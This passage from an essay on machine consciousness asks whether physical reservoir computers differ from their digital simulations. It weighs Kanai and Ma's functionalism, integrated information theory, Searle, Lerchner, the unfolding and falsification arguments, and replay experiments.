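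The trace player fails as soon as the input changes. The other three devices give the same outputs for the same inputs, so an earlier theory by Kanai and Ma treated them as equivalent. In the new paper, they also compare how each device responds to changes in its internal parts, and only the recurrent device matches the original on this test.

The case against the unfolded copy is weaker than the case against the table. If someone briefly sets y to 0 when the recurrent device is in state (0,1), the device's output stays at 0 from then on. Setting the corresponding cell of the unfolded copy to 0 has the same effect on the rest of the chain. The two differ only when someone holds y fixed, because the device has one lasting register where the copy has many that are each used once. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting register matters for consciousness.

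Their main result is that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal and computational organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it still requires critics to name the structure that a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness depends on it.

IIT meets that demand with the cause-effect structure of the hardware. Kanai and Ma answer that choosing transistors as the units is itself an outside observer's choice. They suggest that the right units might be combinations of hardware variables, and that a system might support experience at more than one scale. But they have no rule for choosing the scale, and whether a simulated nanowire network counts as conscious depends on that choice, as it did for the 117-unit computer.

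### Storms, symbols and interpreters

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to think. In his Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for rearranging Chinese characters and produces good answers without understanding them.

Searle's simulated storm can be answered in the same way as Tononi and Koch's simulated star. Consciousness may be more like addition, which a simulation really performs. A simulated fibre loop emits no light, but its forecasts are real forecasts. On Searle's Chinese room, Kanai and Ma agree that following rules is not understanding. But they think that if the whole room had the same internal organisation as a Chinese speaker, Searle would have to say what was still missing.

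Lerchner claims that his argument needs no theory of consciousness, only a correct account of computation. On his account, the voltages in a chip are zeros and ones only because someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, has decided which voltages stand for which symbols. Campero and colleagues give the example of a gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. The gate computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1, and OR if 0 volts does. Lerchner adds that a single sequence of voltages could encode a melody or a series of share prices. He argues that assigning symbols requires concepts and that concepts come from experience, so computation presupposes a conscious being and can't produce one.

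Lerchner extends this to analogue machines, because someone still has to decide that a pattern of charge counts as a readout. In his view, a tank of water or a nanowire network would not be conscious just because it computes. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but he does not say what kind of constitution that would take. A digital processor has a physical constitution too, so the argument by itself doesn't favour unconventional hardware.

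The best reply is that changing the labels doesn't change the causal pattern. Whatever anyone calls the voltages, the gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. In Kanai and Ma's machine, swapping the names 0 and 1 turns XOR into its opposite, XNOR, but the registers affect each other exactly as before. Kanai and Ma count only the structure that stays the same under such relabelling. A functionalist can therefore say that consciousness depends on the causal pattern and not on the labels.

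Lerchner would object that even the pattern depends on a mapmaker, because 2.0 and 2.1 volts are physically different and only a mapmaker treats them as the same symbol. Yet he accepts that a transistor settles into stable states by itself. In a working chip, the next transistor responds almost identically to two slightly different voltages, whether or not anyone has assigned them a symbol. His argument works against the idea that symbols produce experience through their meanings. It does not refute the view that a causal pattern produces experience, unless computation involves meaning by definition, which a functionalist need not accept.

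### Unfolding a reservoir

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the unfolding argument. Scientists can't observe another person's experience, so they infer it from what the person says or does in response to a stimulus. Over any finite period, a feed-forward network, which has no feedback loops, can reproduce the responses of a recurrent one. IIT assigns integrated information to many recurrent networks but none to a feed-forward one. Two systems can therefore give the same evidence of experience while the theory assigns experience to only one of them. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal-structure theories such as IIT are false if the evidence counts equally for both systems, and scientifically untestable if it doesn't.

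A fibre loop illustrates unfolding. The machine built by Paquot and colleagues sends its signal through the same modulator and the same 1.7 kilometres of fibre about 60 times during a spoken word. An engineer could instead build 60 copies of the machine, each passing its signal to the next, with 102 kilometres of fibre in all. Apart from noise, the readout would receive the same values and give the same answer for each word, but the signal would no longer travel in a loop.

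An autonomous run is harder to unfold into a feed-forward copy. The copy is a row of machines that stops producing output after its last stage, while Antonik and colleagues' loop repeated its patterns for about a billion steps. The unfolding argument needs the copy to match the system only for a finite period, because every experiment ends. Still, a self-sustaining system seems to do something that a copy of fixed size can't.

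*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) gives an example that largely removes this difference. Like the tollbooth circuits used earlier to illustrate IIT, its two circuits count eight coins with three bits. In one circuit the bits affect each other in loops and integrated information is above zero, while in the other, influence between the bits runs in only one direction and integrated information is zero. Each bit keeps its own state, so the second circuit can cycle indefinitely, as the first does, without loops between its bits and without getting any bigger.

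Hanson and Walker show that whether evidence could contradict IIT depends on how scientists infer experience. If they infer it from a booth's behaviour, they should infer the same experience for both booths, and IIT is wrong about at least one of them. If they infer it from how the bits affect each other, they are using the same facts that IIT's prediction is based on, so no result could contradict the theory.

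### The problem spreads

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, show that the difficulty is not peculiar to IIT. They divide the data from an experiment into internal data oᵢ, such as a brain scan, and report data oᵣ, such as a pressed button. A theory predicts a set of possible experiences from the internal data, and the experimenter infers one experience from the report. The theory fails if the inferred experience is not in the predicted set:

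inf(oᵣ) ∉ pred(oᵢ)

Suppose a person and a substitute machine both report seeing red, and a theory predicts red for the person and nothing for the machine. Because the reports are the same, we infer the same experience for both, which must contradict at least one of the predictions. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, then for any theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

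A theory could avoid this by tying consciousness to whatever a system can report. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports completely determine the internal data used for prediction, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify, because a mismatch can never occur. They think this may affect global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised systems.

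They trace the problem to how the field tests its theories. A physicist can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check the result with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. Consciousness researchers have no such instrument for experience. They rely on reports, which come from the same physical system that the theory describes.

Kanai and Ma argue that unfolding does not count against their view, because the unfolded copy has a different internal organisation. That is true, but their view also allows two systems with identical reports to differ in experience, so reports alone can't confirm it.

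### Replies from the causal side

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied to Doerig and colleagues in 2019, rejecting the demand that theories of consciousness be judged only by inputs and outputs. They proposed comparing the structure of experiences with the structure of the physical processes behind them. IIT's match between grids and visual space is one example. Kleiner and Hoel object that the structure of human experience fits many possible theories and does not single out IIT's postulates.

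Albantakis (2025) replies differently in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, arguing that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, while a substituted system might have no experience to check against. On this view, researchers should test a theory on people and then apply it to other systems, and a contrary report from the substitute does not refute the theory.

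Kleiner and Hoel consider this restriction too strong. If only human reports counted, the behavior of an animal that seemed to be in agony could never be evidence against a theory that predicted the animal felt nothing. They add that substitutions may be possible inside a human brain, for example if magnetic stimulation changed the internal activity without changing the report.

Albantakis has good reason to give human reports more weight, and a theory can gain support by explaining which brain states people remember and which they don't. But experiments of this kind can't test what the theory implies about an unfolded copy. That implication is an extrapolation, and it is only as credible as the theory's other support makes it. It is therefore too strong to call causal-structure theories false, and only some of their consequences are untestable. Functionalists are in no better position with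 reservoirs, because reservoirs make no reports about experience.

### Replaying the states

A recording removes even the possibility of responding differently. Someone could store the brightness of every node during a fibre loop's autonomous run and later force the light through the same values, and the readout would give the same output. Maksymov's long forecasts with solitary waves already relied partly on a recording of this kind.

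Researchers in Berlin and Tartu simulated a subtler kind of replay in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), using an artificial brain with five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated one node and made only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage under green light, then replayed the recording in two ways. One method overwrote each neuron's voltage, so the neurons no longer affected one another. The other used a voltage clamp, a laboratory technique that injects current into a cell only when its voltage departs from a set value.

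With red light and a green recording, the clamp supplied the missing current, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. With green light and a green recording, the neurons already matched the recording, so the clamp injected nothing and signals passed between them just as they would have without it. But the network could no longer respond differently, because the clamp would have corrected any departure from the recording. The researchers call the device a "counterfactual eraser".

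This creates a dilemma for computational functionalism. If only actual activity matters, the replay preserves consciousness, but then overwriting every neuron separately might too, and eventually a scattered set of disconnected neurons would be enough. If what the system could have done but didn't also matters, connecting a device that never intervenes can change or end an experience.

The functionalist can accept the second option. A car with locked steering follows a straight road exactly as other cars do, but it cannot turn. The question is whether consciousness is more like the ability to turn or the movement along the road. Campero and colleagues report the philosopher Colin Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not activity that would never have happened anyway. This favours the comparison with movement.

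This case is easier for IIT because it ties consciousness to what a system could do. The replay greatly reduces integrated information even when the clamp injects no current, just as disabling a silent neuron changes the structure of a silent network. Kanai and Ma's position is less clear. They require a system to respond to interventions in the right way, which the clamp prevents. But they also exclude idle machinery from the organisation that matters, and the clamp is idle during a matching replay.

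Noise affects how this experiment would work on a reservoir. A simulated reservoir without random noise repeats a run digit for digit, so a correcting device would do nothing. In a real fibre loop, the light never returns to quite the same values, so the device would have to intervene at nearly every step, cancelling the new noise and restoring the recorded noise. The paradox is therefore strongest for the simulation. Even with real light, though, the corrections would usually be tiny, and a theory that made consciousness depend on them would be hard to believe.

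### Noise, continuity and exact copies

A simulated reservoir usually represents numbers with a limited number of digits, while the brightness of light varies continuously. In a chaotic system, the resulting rounding errors grow. An error of about 10⁻¹⁶ would take roughly 5,500 steps of the Mackey–Glass series to reach 0.03, but an error as large as the noise in Antonik and colleagues' loop would take only about 460. Two runs of the same loop would therefore diverge from each other much sooner than a program would diverge from the exact equation. If consciousness required an exact trajectory, even a second run of the same loop would not reproduce it.

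A program can instead copy the statistics of the noise, as Antonik and colleagues' simulation did. If the numbers have to be truly random, a computer can take them from thermal noise in a circuit. Continuity adds little in such a device, because 1% noise limits a brightness measurement to about a hundred distinguishable levels, or about seven binary digits, while an ordinary program stores numbers to 53.

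Kanai and Ma deal with inexact copies by assuming that a difference in organisation smaller than ε causes a difference in experience smaller than Lε, where L is a constant. Nobody has measured L or shown that it exists. If a tiny physical change could cause a large change in experience, a program would have to copy that physical detail too.

Noise matters in another way under the 2025 revision of IIT, which assigns no integrated information to a fully deterministic system. Adding random numbers to a simulated reservoir makes the simulated nodes unpredictable, but it does not make the transistors respond unpredictably to their inputs. This gives a physical reservoir an advantage only if we already accept that consciousness depends on the hardware.

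Campero and colleagues discuss the more radical possibility that brains rely on processes no digital computer can calculate, in which case a program could not reproduce everything brains do. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that some differential equations have solutions that cannot be computed, even from a computable starting point. Nobody knows whether brains rely on such solutions, or whether consciousness would require them. The reservoirs described here are unlikely to rely on them, because their noise hides the fine detail in which such a solution would differ from a good approximation.

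Timing is easier to copy. In the usual theory of computation, only the number of steps matters, so a program could in principle take a thousand years over one step and still perform the same computation. Campero and colleagues suggest that if real time matters for consciousness, a functionalist can include it in the description of the computation. A simulated reservoir would then have to run at the right speed, which is a practical difficulty rather than one of principle. It would be easier to match the speed of a film of water than that of light in a loop, because the light signal changes much faster.

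One difference, independent of precision and speed, is that an analogue device represents a larger number with a larger physical quantity, so similar values have similar physical states. A memristor's conductance changes slightly when its value goes from 7 to 8, whereas in ordinary binary all four bits flip, from 0111 to 1000. Someone who thinks that similar experiences need similar physical states could name this as the structure that a program lacks, which is the kind of answer Kanai and Ma ask for. But a digital chip could also represent a number by how many wires are on. Going from 7 to 8 would then change a single wire, though this code needs far more wires than binary.
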